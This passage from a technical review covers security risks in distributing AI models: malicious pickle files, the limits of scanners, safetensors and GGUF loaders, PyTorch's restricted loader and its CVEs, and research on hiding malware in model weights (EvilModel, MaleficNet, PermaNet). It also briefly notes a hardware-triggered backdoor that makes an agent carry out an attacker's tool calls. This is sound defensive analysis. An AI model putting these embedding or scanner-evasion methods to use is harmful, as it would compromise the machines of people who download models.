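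The argument against relying on scanners is that attackers can use them too. PickleScan and ModelScan are free, so anyone can change a malicious file until it passes, then upload it. Their success with old malware is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a careful attacker. They also don't look for some kinds of attack, which is why none of them flagged the GGUF trojan. A "safe" label may even persuade someone to open a stranger's pickle file that they would otherwise have avoided. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says that people who download models from public sites have "little to no protection" against malicious files, although the company makes a competing scanner.

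*The Art of Hide and Seek* adds that repeated false alarms have a "cry wolf" effect, so that users stop reading the warnings. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on users, and none of the other studies here measured whether a "safe" label makes people less careful.

Ali and Case found that about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned on Hugging Face was malicious. PickleScan would have caught 23 of the 41 malicious models, leaving 18 among roughly 98,000 models without a warning, or about one in 5,500. These figures suggest that a clean PickleScan result roughly halves an already small risk. It doesn't reduce the risk from an attacker who ran PickleScan on the file before uploading it.

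## File formats and loaders that refuse to run code

Loading a file in a safe format cannot run code chosen by the file's author, provided the loading software works as its developers intended. The loader treats any bytes an attacker puts in the file as numbers, names or text. A scanner, by contrast, tries to detect malicious code in files that can still run code when loaded.

The proviso is needed because the loading software determines what happens to a file's contents, as the attacks on Keras's JSON files showed. Digregorio and colleagues concluded that the choice of file format cannot guarantee safe loading. This is true of the format alone, but loaders differ greatly in how much they do with a file's contents. A loader that copies numbers into arrays has far fewer places to go wrong than one that rebuilds Python objects.

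The word "safe" can also mislead, because a model can be malicious even if its format and loader meet the definition. In November, The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reported on a backdoor built by the security company CertiK. The backdoor uses small differences in how machines calculate with fractional numbers to make an AI agent carry out the attacker's tool calls only on particular hardware. The damage comes from what the agent does with the model's output after loading has finished.

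A safe format doesn't rule out hidden data either, because a good loader reproduces every number exactly, including numbers that hide a payload. The loader may also have bugs, which the proviso excludes but an attacker could exploit. And the definition covers only one file, while a model usually comes as a folder. The Transformers flaw that Pluto Security reported in 2026 worked through the settings file, so insisting on safe weights would not have protected users from it.

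### How safetensors works

A safetensors file has three parts, according to Docs.rs' *Safetensors*, a copy of the project's early documentation. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON that lists each array's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions, and may also contain free text. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

Suppose a model's first array has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of 16-bit numbers. It needs 2,000,000 bytes, so the header should list it as starting at byte 0 of the data and ending at byte 2,000,000. The loader multiplies the dimensions by the size of each number and rejects the file if the result doesn't match the length of that range. The next array has to start exactly where the last one ended, and the final array has to end where the file does. The loader never looks up a function by name during this procedure, so it doesn't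 need a list of forbidden functions.

According to the format notes on Docs.rs, the ban on gaps and leftover bytes is meant to prevent *polyglots*, files that are valid in two formats at once. One program might open a polyglot as a harmless table of weights while another opens the same bytes as a Keras model containing code. A scanner that recognised only the first format would approve the file.

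The rule blocks the GGUF trojan's hiding place, since a model with a program added after the last array would not load. But the rule restricts only where the bytes are. The loader doesn't check whether the numbers inside an array are sensible, and it accepts even infinities and NaN (not-a-number) values.

### The 2023 audit

The ban on leftover bytes came from an outside review of the safetensors library. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, working with Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI, hired Trail of Bits to do the review. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems, none rated high severity. Three were rated medium, three low and three informational, and one was unrated.

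The auditors' most notable finding was that the safetensors loader checked whether the arrays followed one another but not whether the file ended after the last one. To show what this allowed, they made four polyglots, combining safetensors with Keras, PDF, ZIP and a TensorFlow data format respectively. Their report is also a polyglot, which opens as a PDF and can be unzipped to get the four examples. By 26 April 2023, Hugging Face had changed the loader to reject such files.

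Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems. It tried to fix the tenth, which concerned arrays of size zero, but withdrew the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain such arrays.

JSON's rules don't settle what a program should do when a safetensors header lists the same name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects the file, but others keep the first entry or the last, so two programs could load different weights from one file. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format and adding a signature and version number at the start. Hugging Face improved the documentation, but the header is still JSON. Independent safetensors loaders therefore might not perform all the checks that the official one does.

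EleutherAI announced the results as *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, but the audit's conclusions were more reserved. Two consultants spent five days on it. They rated the library's arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak, and reported that its behaviour on malicious input was largely untested.

Still, the auditors described no file that could make the loader run an attacker's program, only files that could crash or confuse it. They rated memory safety as strong because the core library is written in Rust and contains no "unsafe" code, which switches off some of the language's protections against memory errors. A mistake in such a library usually causes a crash. The auditors found the project's own code running an attacker's instructions in only one place, a script for converting old PyTorch files.

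### Who uses safetensors

In April 2026, Hugging Face gave the safetensors project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which now holds its trademark and code. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the work. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's hub and others. Kellas and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in the format.

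PyTorch has been slower to move away from pickle. Its *Safetensors* page states that "Loading a Safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code on your machine", but its save function still writes pickles by default. The April announcement mentions work to let PyTorch use safetensors internally but gives no date. Changing PyTorch's default format would probably do more than any warning, since many people save models in whatever format the library picks.

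Weights stored in a safe format can still come with unsafe files. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file recording the training settings. The models run without this file, but a program that loads everything in the folder would run any code the file contained.

### GGUF is looser

GGUF also stores named arrays and settings, and its loaders don't look up functions named in the file, so it is a safe format by the definition above. However, the software also runs the file's chat template, which is a small program written by the file's author. GGUF therefore stays safe only if the template engine can do nothing but produce text, a condition that the 2024 llama-cpp-python flaw broke.

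The other difference is that GGUF loaders ignore bytes after the last array without warning, as Düzgün points out. Düzgün counts four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden, and real malware has used two of them.

This tolerance doesn't seem to serve much purpose. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden bytes and leaves the weights unchanged. Developers of GGUF loaders could probably adopt the safetensors rule, with an allowance for the short padding that aligns the format's arrays. The rule would have forced the trojan's author to find another place for an 11-megabyte program, but it would not have stopped the poisoned templates, which are an ordinary part of the file.

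GGUF loaders also have a worse record of bugs. llama.cpp, which many other programs build on, is written in C and C++, which don't prevent memory errors the way Rust does. *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a calculation in its GGUF reader that could overflow, causing the program to set aside too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the file's data past the end. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file in 2025 but missed some places. *Security Advisory* (2026), which a researcher posted on the security site Openwall in May, lists several more flaws in the C++ reader and its Python counterpart, one of them critical.

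However, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* reports a 24-hour test that ran a GGUF reader more than 12 million times on mutated files without a crash. The test was published in September, so it may well have used a version with the earlier bugs fixed. Random mutation is also bad at finding errors that occur only when a particular field contains a particular very large number, which a person reading the code can spot. The published flaws are better evidence about the software's history, but the test is modest evidence that the easily found bugs are gone.

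ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stores the network's operations as well as its weights. Kellas and colleagues write that an attacker could abuse the operations in ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format in some settings, though they knew of no real attacks. Whether ONNX is safe therefore depends on which operations the software running it allows.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

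For existing pickle files, a restricted loader reads the instructions as usual but stops if they refer to a function outside an approved list. PyTorch added one in version 1.13 as an option called `weights_only`, which has been on by default since version 2.6. Its list contains the functions needed to rebuild PyTorch's arrays and little else. Users can add functions to the list, but must judge for themselves which ones are harmless.

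A restricted loader uses a permitted list, as do some scanners, such as Fickling. Fickling raises many false alarms, so the user has to interpret its warnings, whereas a restricted loader stops before a forbidden function can run.

A critical vulnerability disclosed in April 2025 let a malicious model run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with weights_only on (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32434*, 2025). Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out in the advisory that people were using the setting to protect themselves because PyTorch's own documentation treated it as safe (reproduced in Docker Scout, *CVE-2025-32434*).

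Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the setting the default. The flaw affected only users of older versions who had turned the setting on. Those who had left it off were already exposed to any malicious pickle.

It also undermined other projects' fixes. vLLM's developers had responded to an earlier report of malicious models by turning on weights_only, but according to Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass*, this didn't solve the problem for anyone running vLLM with PyTorch older than 2.6.

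A second flaw followed in January 2026, and this one affected the default setting. In versions before 2.10, a malicious file could corrupt memory while PyTorch loaded it with weights_only on, potentially letting the attacker run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes the flaw to missing checks on the pickle's instructions and on its descriptions of the stored numbers, and rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

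An approved list of functions doesn't stop that kind of attack, because the attack exploits the code that applies the list. After two serious flaws in about nine months, it makes sense to keep PyTorch up to date and to prefer safetensors where there is a choice. The setting is still worth leaving on, because it blocks the simple attacks that make up most of what researchers have found on Hugging Face.

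### A list for each library

A single fixed list of allowed functions cannot suit every library. Kellas and colleagues tried to trace the files in the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories on Hugging Face and succeeded for 1,426. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that `weights_only` forbids. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

Their own loader, PickleBall, instead works out a separate list of permitted classes and functions for each library. A text-analysis library, for example, defines its model object as a class whose attributes each have a type. Before anyone opens a model, PickleBall reads this source code and follows the chain from the main class to its attributes, their attributes and so on. It then permits only the classes and functions needed to rebuild that object. A function that runs system commands isn't needed, so an attacker's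 call to one isn't permitted.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call, since many things need to be imported but never called. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall keeps loading and substitutes a dummy object, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. This is useful because many models contain data left over from training, such as optimiser details, that isn't needed to run them.

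The researchers tested it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones:

| Loader | Harmless models loaded (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights_only | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |

weights_only loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four: flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two generations of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four, but failed to load two from another speech library that weights_only handled. The test set is also harder to load than a typical selection from the hub, because the researchers chose libraries that define their own model classes. That is probably why weights_only failed on 38% of the test models but affected only 15% of the popular repositories.

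YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent naming, where a model may refer to a component by a shorter name than the one in the library's code, so the two don't match. Qin and colleagues, who built a rival tool, point out that YOLO models also use functions that an attacker could misuse. Better engineering would fix the failures if naming is the only cause, but if the models need any of those functions, any list of allowed functions that lets them load also gives an attacker something useful.

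PickleBall stopped all 84 attacks, but this result is weaker than it looks because none of them tried to exploit the functions PickleBall permits. Of the 84, 82 were models and pickles that scanners had already found on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners, not restricted loaders. All of them call functions that don't belong in a model.

For the newer YOLO library, PickleBall allowed files to fetch 1,816 items and call 61 functions. The harmless models in the test fetched only 63 items and called 11 functions, and some of those weren't on PickleBall's lists. An attacker could try to combine permitted calls into something harmful. The researchers acknowledge this but knew of no such attack on PickleBall or weights_only when they wrote the paper. The hardest method in the later *ShadowPickle* test got past PyTorch's restricted loader, though it needed more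 than the model file alone.

PickleBall is fast. Building a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and checking a file against it added less than a millisecond. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their tool could analyse it, and somebody has to rebuild each list when its library changes. They suggest that the libraries' developers rebuild the lists with each release. That seems sensible, but it relies on people who have sometimes responded to a blocked model by switching the restriction off.

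### The price of leaving pickle

Converting old models is the permanent solution, and it is easy for ordinary weights. By January 2025, people had used Hugging Face's conversion tool on 35,094 repositories, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. Owners accepted 93% of the conversion requests from Hugging Face staff, but 84.3% of the requests from outsiders were still open.

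The study takes this to mean that most developers either distrust the tool or don't want it. But many owners may never look at an old repository again, which would produce the same figures. There is some reason for distrust, because a converted file is only useful if it gives the same results as the original, and developers discussed automating that check.

A converter also has to open the dangerous file. The script that Dahlgren and colleagues reviewed loaded pickles without restriction, so a malicious model could run code on the machine doing the conversion. They advised turning on `weights_only` or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, which helps someone running the script by hand but not a service that runs it automatically.

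In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could take over the hub's conversion service by submitting a malicious model to it. The attacker could then impersonate the service's bot to propose changes to any repository on the site under a name that owners had reason to trust, and could tamper with other models submitted for conversion. The resulting safetensors files would run no code when loaded, but the attacker could have replaced their weights.

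Models that contain more than arrays are harder to convert to safetensors. The format cannot store Python objects, so a library that saves whole objects has to split them into numbers for the file and code that rebuilds the rest. If that code goes into the library, users get it from developers they already trust. If the uploader puts it in a Python file beside the weights, users need trust_remote_code to load the model, which lets the uploader's code run.

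## Hiding data in the values of the weights

A safetensors loader checks where a model's weights are stored in the file, but it accepts almost any values for them. An attacker can therefore hide a payload in a file of any format, including the safe ones, by changing those values. None of the malicious models described so far worked this way. Public knowledge of the method comes from researchers, who have tested how much data fits into a model, how much accuracy the model loses, and whether the payload survives later changes to the model.

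### Why weights have room to spare

Training changes each weight many times, usually by a tiny fraction of its value, and the software needs many digits to record these changes. A finished model does not need most of those digits.

In a 32-bit weight, overwriting the lowest eight bits moves the value by about 0.003% at most. The same eight bits matter far more in a smaller format. This table gives the largest change that overwriting the lowest bits can cause in a single weight:

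| Bits overwritten | 32-bit format | 16-bit format with ten digit bits | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Lowest 8 | 0.003% | 25% | Almost fourfold |
| Lowest 16 | 0.8% | Whole weight lost | Whole weight lost |

These are worst cases. The typical change is smaller because about half of the overwritten bits already have the right value by chance. The changes in the bfloat16 column become so large because bfloat16 has only seven digit bits, so overwriting eight bits also overwrites one that sets the scale.

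A bfloat16 number is a 32-bit floating-point number with its lower 16 bits removed. In a 32-bit model with 7 billion weights, those lower bits take up 14 gigabytes, and a developer who publishes the model in bfloat16 discards them all. Quantizing to four bits leaves even less spare room, so hidden data replaces bits the model was probably using.

Large models partly make up for this with their size. Hiding one bit in every hundred weights of a 7-billion-weight model would still store almost 9 megabytes.

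### How many bits a model can lose

The simplest way to measure spare precision is to overwrite more and more of it until the model stops working. In *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with three networks they had trained to classify malware into ten families. They replaced the lowest bits of every weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one more bit each time, and measured the accuracy after each step.

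All three networks had at least 20 spare bits in each 32-bit weight. The simplest started at 84% accuracy and stayed above 80% with 21 bits gone. A type of network used for images could lose 22 bits, and a transformer, the design behind today's language models, could lose 24. Accuracy hardly changed up to those points and then fell steeply.

The paper's totals in megabytes and gigabytes are eight times too large because it counts bits as bytes. For example, it reports 3.92 gigabytes of hidden space in the transformer. The network has about 176 million weights with three spare bytes each, so the correct figure is roughly half a gigabyte.

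In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023), Agrawal, Jou and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten types of model with the same malware collection, but set a stricter limit, stopping before accuracy dropped by 1%. The simplest network from the earlier study then had 19 spare bits instead of 21, so these counts depend partly on how much accuracy loss the researchers accepted.

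The spare room ranged from 14 to 27 bits per weight. The smallest model had 2,560 weights and could hide 7 kilobytes, while Inception V3, an image classifier, could hide about 45 megabytes. The Inception V3 layers that the researchers had retrained to recognise malware had 25 spare bits per weight, compared with only 14 in the layers they had left unchanged. The retrained layers used about two million weights to distinguish ten malware families, which is probably far more than they needed.

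I suspect most of these counts are too high for models with harder tasks. Overwriting 24 bits of a weight destroys all its digits and part of its scale, leaving only the sign and a rough size. A network that still classifies perfectly after that must have had an easy task. Zhang and colleagues also expect that harder problems would leave less room for hidden data. Neither group tested a model that writes text.

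### From stolen data to hidden malware

In an early example from 2017, Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a dishonest supplier of training software could steal a customer's training data by making the customer's model store the data in its weights and then extracting it from the finished model. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which a malicious add-on to the training software hides a model owner's training settings in the weights that the owner later publishes.

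StegoNet, by Tao Liu and colleagues (2020), hid malware in a model's weights using four methods. The first overwrote the lowest bits of the weights. The second overwrote whole weights, then retrained the others to compensate. The other two looked for weights whose values or signs already matched pieces of the payload, so most weights stayed almost unchanged. These two methods did little harm to the model, but they held much less data and needed a long list of positions to reassemble the payload.

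*EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that StegoNet could hide data equal to at most about 15% of the model's size without a loss of accuracy. StegoNet reached this embedding rate with the method that retrained the model.

StegoNet's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the size of the model. In the figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce, ResNet50, an image classifier of about 98 megabytes, lost only half a percentage point of accuracy with 12.8 megabytes of malware in its lowest bits. MobileNet, a much smaller classifier designed for phones, fell from 70.9% to 0.2% with a payload of just 372 kilobytes. StegoNet probably changed more important bits in the small models, since later work filled the lower half of each MobileNet weight without any loss of accuracy.

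### EvilModel

Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, overwrote whole neurons. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. Many neurons in a large network contribute little, so the researchers expected they could sacrifice some.

One method replaces three of the four bytes in each of a neuron's weights and keeps the remaining byte in a normal range, so that no weight becomes extremely large. A weight of 0.0118 could end up anywhere between about 0.0078 and 0.0312. This ruins the neuron but stops it from overwhelming the others.

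The researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier design from 2012, and trained it to recognise ten kinds of clothing in small grey pictures. They hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in the 178-megabyte model while reducing its accuracy by less than 1%. None of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal raised an alert, although at least half of them had recognised each of eight malware samples from the experiments when the researchers uploaded the samples without hiding them in a model.

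According to the follow-up paper, the attacker has to retrain the model after hiding the data to reach the headline figure of 36.9 megabytes, and can hide 26.8 megabytes without retraining. The figure also depended on the choice of layer. AlexNet has two large layers of 4,096 neurons near its output. The later one could lose 2,285 neurons for a 1% drop in accuracy, and the earlier one only 55. AlexNet is also far larger than it needs to be to sort clothes into ten categories, so I would treat the result as close to a best case.

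*EvilModel 2.0* tested the idea more broadly, with ten public image classifiers, 19 malware samples and 550 altered models. The classifiers ranged from 4.7 to 548 megabytes, and all sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, a much harder task than recognising clothes. The paper's best method changed the weights less than the first one did. It overwrote only the lower two bytes of each weight, so a weight of about 0.0118 stayed between 0.01172 and 0.01178.

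With this method, accuracy barely changed in any of the ten models, however much malware they carried. SqueezeNet, a 4.74-megabyte classifier, had the highest embedding rate. It carried 2.3 megabytes of malware, or 48.52% of its size, against the method's limit of 50%. Its accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 58.18% before and 58.23% after.

Overwriting three bytes worked much worse in small models. The same payload cut SqueezeNet's accuracy to 2.6% or 0.8%, depending on how the researchers chose the remaining byte. Large models were barely affected. VGG19, the largest of the ten, lost less than 0.04 percentage points of accuracy with 19.9 megabytes hidden in it.

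When the researchers overwrote three bytes per weight in a classifier called GoogLeNet, its accuracy was exactly 62.462% with each of 17 payloads, from 8 kilobytes to 7.1 megabytes, and dropped to 51% with the next larger one, 12.8 megabytes. The identical scores look suspicious because even harmless changes usually move accuracy by a few thousandths of a point. The 17 smaller payloads most likely went into weights that the test never used.

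In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar embedding rate in a model made for phones. They hid 2.09 megabytes in a 4.73-megabyte model, which reduced its accuracy by 0.4%.

*EvilModel 2.0* overwrites the same two bytes that bfloat16 leaves out. Its results are therefore good evidence that image classifiers work well without those bytes, and for this reason it recommends that software developers switch to smaller number formats. Language-model developers have largely done so, mainly to save memory and time. A model published in bfloat16 lacks the space that made a rate of 48.52% possible.

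A high embedding rate matters mostly for small models. The trojan that Düzgün found in GGUF files was 11.47 megabytes, which is more than twice the size of SqueezeNet but less than 0.1% of a 7-billion-weight language model stored at 16 bits per weight. Many attacks need far less space; the malicious pickles that Rapid7 analysed were 495 bytes each. An attacker using a language model cares more about whether the payload survives and the model still works.

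### Spreading each bit over many weights

The methods above are fragile because each piece of the payload depends on one particular weight. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data, changes nearly every weight a little. This introduces random errors into the hidden program, which usually stop it from running.

MaleficNet, first published in 2022, was designed to fix this. *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta et al., 2024) describes the second version. It uses a technique from the 1950s, when military engineers spread a radio signal over many frequencies to hide it from an enemy and make it hard to jam.

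MaleficNet treats the weights as a noisy radio channel. It encodes each bit of the payload by moving many weights very slightly up or down in a random-looking pattern. In the experiments, 100 bits shared the same 600 weights, and each bit changed all 600. Someone who knows the patterns can recover a bit by combining all 600 weights. The bit's changes reinforce one another, so their total is 600 times a single change. The weights' own values mostly cancel out, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of weights, to about 24 times a typical weight. The bit can therefore be read even when each change is much smaller than the weight it alters.

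MaleficNet also uses error correction, the technique that lets a scratched disc still play. It stores as many check bits as payload bits, and the decoder uses them to correct bits it misread.

This robustness leaves much less room for the payload. The largest payload that Hitaj and colleagues tested was 1.88 megabytes. In VGG16, an image classifier with 134 million weights, that is an embedding rate of about 0.35%, less than a hundredth of the rate *EvilModel 2.0* achieved in SqueezeNet. The accuracy loss was also larger, with VGG16 falling from 73.4% to 71.7%.

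Smaller models could hold less data before losing accuracy. ResNet101, with 42.5 million weights, lost 2.5 points of accuracy with a payload of 0.59 megabytes. DenseNet, with 7 million weights, lost about one point with 20 kilobytes and almost ten points with 80 kilobytes. The researchers counted any loss above ten points as a failure, and every larger payload failed in DenseNet.

Hitaj and colleagues report that accuracy on image tasks falls by about two points at most when the model has enough room for the payload. But their own results include larger drops, such as 4.7 points for a ResNet101 that classified cats and dogs and carried a 0.41-megabyte payload. They acknowledge that nobody can predict a model's capacity beforehand, so an attacker would have to find it by trial and error.

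The test on Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, is the most relevant to current models because its weights were already in bfloat16. The researchers hid each of twelve malware samples in it and ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The clean model scored 45.3%. The altered versions scored between 44.3% and 46.3%, and several beat the original, so most of the variation is probably noise. However, the two largest payloads produced the lowest scores, about one point below the clean model's. MMLU is also a fairly coarse test and might miss a subtle decline in the model's writing or coding.

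The evidence that MaleficNet's payloads survive changes to a model comes from image classifiers and the smallest of the twelve payloads, a 20-kilobyte sample of the Stuxnet computer worm. The researchers hid the sample in several classifiers and retrained them for new tasks. In one case they retrained a network for three tasks in a row and could still recover the whole payload. It also survived pruning, a common way to shrink a model by setting individual weights to zero. Earlier methods lost their payloads under the same treatment.

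It isn't clear how far this carries over to payloads of a megabyte or more. A larger payload leaves fewer weights for each bit, so it would probably tolerate less disturbance. The researchers also acknowledge that data hidden with MaleficNet doesn't survive removing whole neurons or quantizing the model after embedding.

Hitaj and colleagues also applied the method to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their private data. Each participant sends weight changes to a central server, which averages them. The averaging would scramble an ordinary hidden payload, but in simulations with 100 participants, a single malicious one got a payload into the shared model in one round of training whenever the server selected that participant. The model's accuracy didn't visibly change. The attacker had to wait until training had settled down. Every other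 participant would then download the payload with the next version of the model, although something would still have to extract and run it.

### Using the order of the neurons

All of these methods change at least some numbers or, like two of StegoNet's, need a list of positions. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, September 2026) introduces PermaNet, a method that stores data without changing the set of numbers.

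The method works because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Each neuron produces one number, and the next layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up. If you swap two neurons, together with the weights leading into and out of them, the next layer adds the same products in a different order and gets the same total. A layer with thousands of neurons can therefore be stored in an enormous number of orders without changing what it computes, and the choice of order can encode a message.

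If a table of weights has 26 different rows, there are 26 choices for the top row, 25 for the next and so on, which makes 26 × 25 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible orderings. The largest power of two below that number is 2⁸⁸, so the order of the rows can encode 88 bits, or 11 bytes, which is enough for a short word. In general, the order of *n* different rows can encode log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down.

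The recipient doesn't need a copy of the original model. Both sides only need to agree on a rule for sorting the rows into a standard order, because the message is encoded in how the file's row order differs from it.

Capacity grows faster than the number of rows. With 26 rows, each row contributes about 3.4 bits, and with 14,336 rows, each contributes about 12.4. Mistral 7B, a language model with roughly 7 billion weights, has 32 layers with 14,336 reorderable neurons each, so each layer can hold about 22 kilobytes. A further ordering, which has to be the same throughout the model, adds about 5 kilobytes, bringing the total to 714 kilobytes.

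Wood and Stringer calculated the capacity of nine models. These are some of them:

| Model | Hidden capacity |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 714 KB |
| Llama 3 8B | 714 KB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.0 MB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.7 MB |

Llama 3 8B has about a billion more weights than Mistral 7B but no more capacity, because the extra weights are for a larger vocabulary and don't add any neurons to reorder. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have high capacity for their size because each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the neurons in each can be reordered independently. The last two models in the table were too large for the researchers to test, so their figures are only calculated.

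These capacities are tiny compared with the models, about 0.005% of the file for Mistral 7B. That is still enough for nine of the twelve malware samples in the MaleficNet experiments, but the 11.47-megabyte GGUF trojan would be about 16 times too large.

To check their calculation, Wood and Stringer filled Mistral 7B to its limit with a harmless animated picture from Wikimedia Commons, padded to 714,470 bytes. They saved the model as a safetensors file and recovered the picture perfectly. The file was valid in every respect that a safetensors loader checks.

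Reordering would leave the model's answers unchanged if computers did exact arithmetic, but they round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The researchers ran the original and reordered models on the same 500 sentences from Wikipedia and compared their predictions for each next piece of text. The two models agreed on the most likely continuation at 98.7% of positions. A version of Mistral 7B quantized to eight bits, which most users consider practically as good as the original, agreed with the original at 98.4%. When the full lists of probabilities were compared, the reordered model was somewhat further from the original than the eight-bit one.

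Wood and Stringer confirmed that rounding was the cause by repeating the test on TinyLlama with more precise 32-bit arithmetic, which raised agreement to 100%. They didn't test the altered models on exams or practical tasks, but users would probably not notice a difference, since random reordering has effects similar to those of the mildest quantization.

PermaNet lacks MaleficNet's robustness. Quantizing or pruning the model ruins the message, because the rows no longer sort into the same standard order. The researchers assume that the victim uses the model exactly as downloaded.

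Pierre Fernandez and colleagues had already used the same reordering of weights to watermark language models, in a 2024 paper that Wood and Stringer credit.

### The methods compared

| Method | Tested on | Capacity shown | Accuracy cost | Survives later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegoNet, 2020 | Image classifiers | About 15% of the model | None at that rate, with retraining; severe in small models | No |
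| EvilModel, 2021 | AlexNet | 36.9 MB in 178 MB (21%) | Under 1%, with retraining | No |
| EvilModel 2.0, 2021 | Ten image classifiers | 2.3 MB in 4.74 MB (48.5%) | Practically none | No |
| MaleficNet 2.0, 2024 | Image classifiers, password guessers and Llama 2 | 1.88 MB in VGG16 (0.35%) and in Llama 2 (0.01%) | 1.7 points in VGG16, about 1 point in Llama 2 | Fine-tuning and light pruning, in tests with 20 KB; not quantization |
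| PermaNet, 2026 | Language models | 714 KB in Mistral 7B (0.005%) | Same first choice of next text 98.7% of the time | Not quantization or pruning |

The high embedding rates in the first three rows come from 32-bit image classifiers, most of them designed before 2020. Only MaleficNet and PermaNet have results for language models in the 16-bit formats that developers now use, and their rates are thousands of times lower.

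Wood and Stringer hid data in the lowest bytes and the signs of TinyLlama's weights to test a defence against the older methods. But they first loaded the model in 32 bits, which gives each weight two more bytes than its usual bfloat16 format. An attacker could get the same space by publishing a language model in 32 bits, but the file would be twice the normal size, which might make people wonder why.

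## Whether a payload in the weights can act on its own

A program hidden in a model's weights does nothing until other software on the victim's machine extracts it and starts it. Sceptics argue that weights are only numbers that the software running the model multiplies and adds. They also argue that an attacker who can run the extracting code already controls the machine and could install malware in easier ways. They conclude that attackers gain little by hiding a program in the weights.

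Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity researcher and consultant, made this case in Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI’s ‘Neurons’ and It Worked Scarily Well* when *EvilModel* came out in 2021. Olejnik said that needing custom extraction code "means that the targeted systems may already be under attacker control", which reduces the need to hide extra malware. Olejnik also said that antivirus software could catch the malware once the extraction code had reassembled it, and that the software missed the malware in the weights only because nobody was looking there.

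Olejnik makes a more cautious version of the general argument, writing that the target "may" already belong to the attacker and that hiding a whole piece of malware in a model doesn't offer the attacker much. Olejnik doesn't say the method is useless.

TechTalks' December 2021 article *Neural networks can hide malware, researchers find* reached the opposite conclusion, calling infected networks "a real threat to the future of deep learning". Its reasons are that scanners miss the payload and that most developers use downloaded models unchanged. Both reasons concern how the payload gets onto the machine. The article addresses the step Olejnik questioned only by saying that a piece of software extracts and runs the malware.

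### What researchers assume about the trigger

*EvilModel* describes an attack that needs a malicious "receiver" program on the victim's device, so the payload in the weights cannot act on its own. According to Vice, the receiver reassembles the malware and can also download the infected model as an update. Other designs are claimed to work without such a program.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *StegoNet*, describe their infected model as self-contained. They imagined a victim running it on an isolated computer that the attacker couldn't reach over the internet, so they chose a physical trigger. Their prototype ran on a small Nvidia computer with a camera, and the payload started when a printed chessboard came into the camera's view. It deleted the user's files, ran code from a remote source and then froze the system. A fully isolated computer couldn't have run the remote code, so the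 demonstration doesn't quite match the scenario. Getting the model to recognise the chessboard reliably took some work, because small changes in angle and light altered its output.

But the chessboard only determined when the payload ran. The code that extracted and started it wasn't in the weights. The researchers had added it to the model's final calculation by exploiting unsafe loading, the same weakness that makes pickle dangerous. They list some known software flaws that an attacker could use instead, but say this part is "not our focus".

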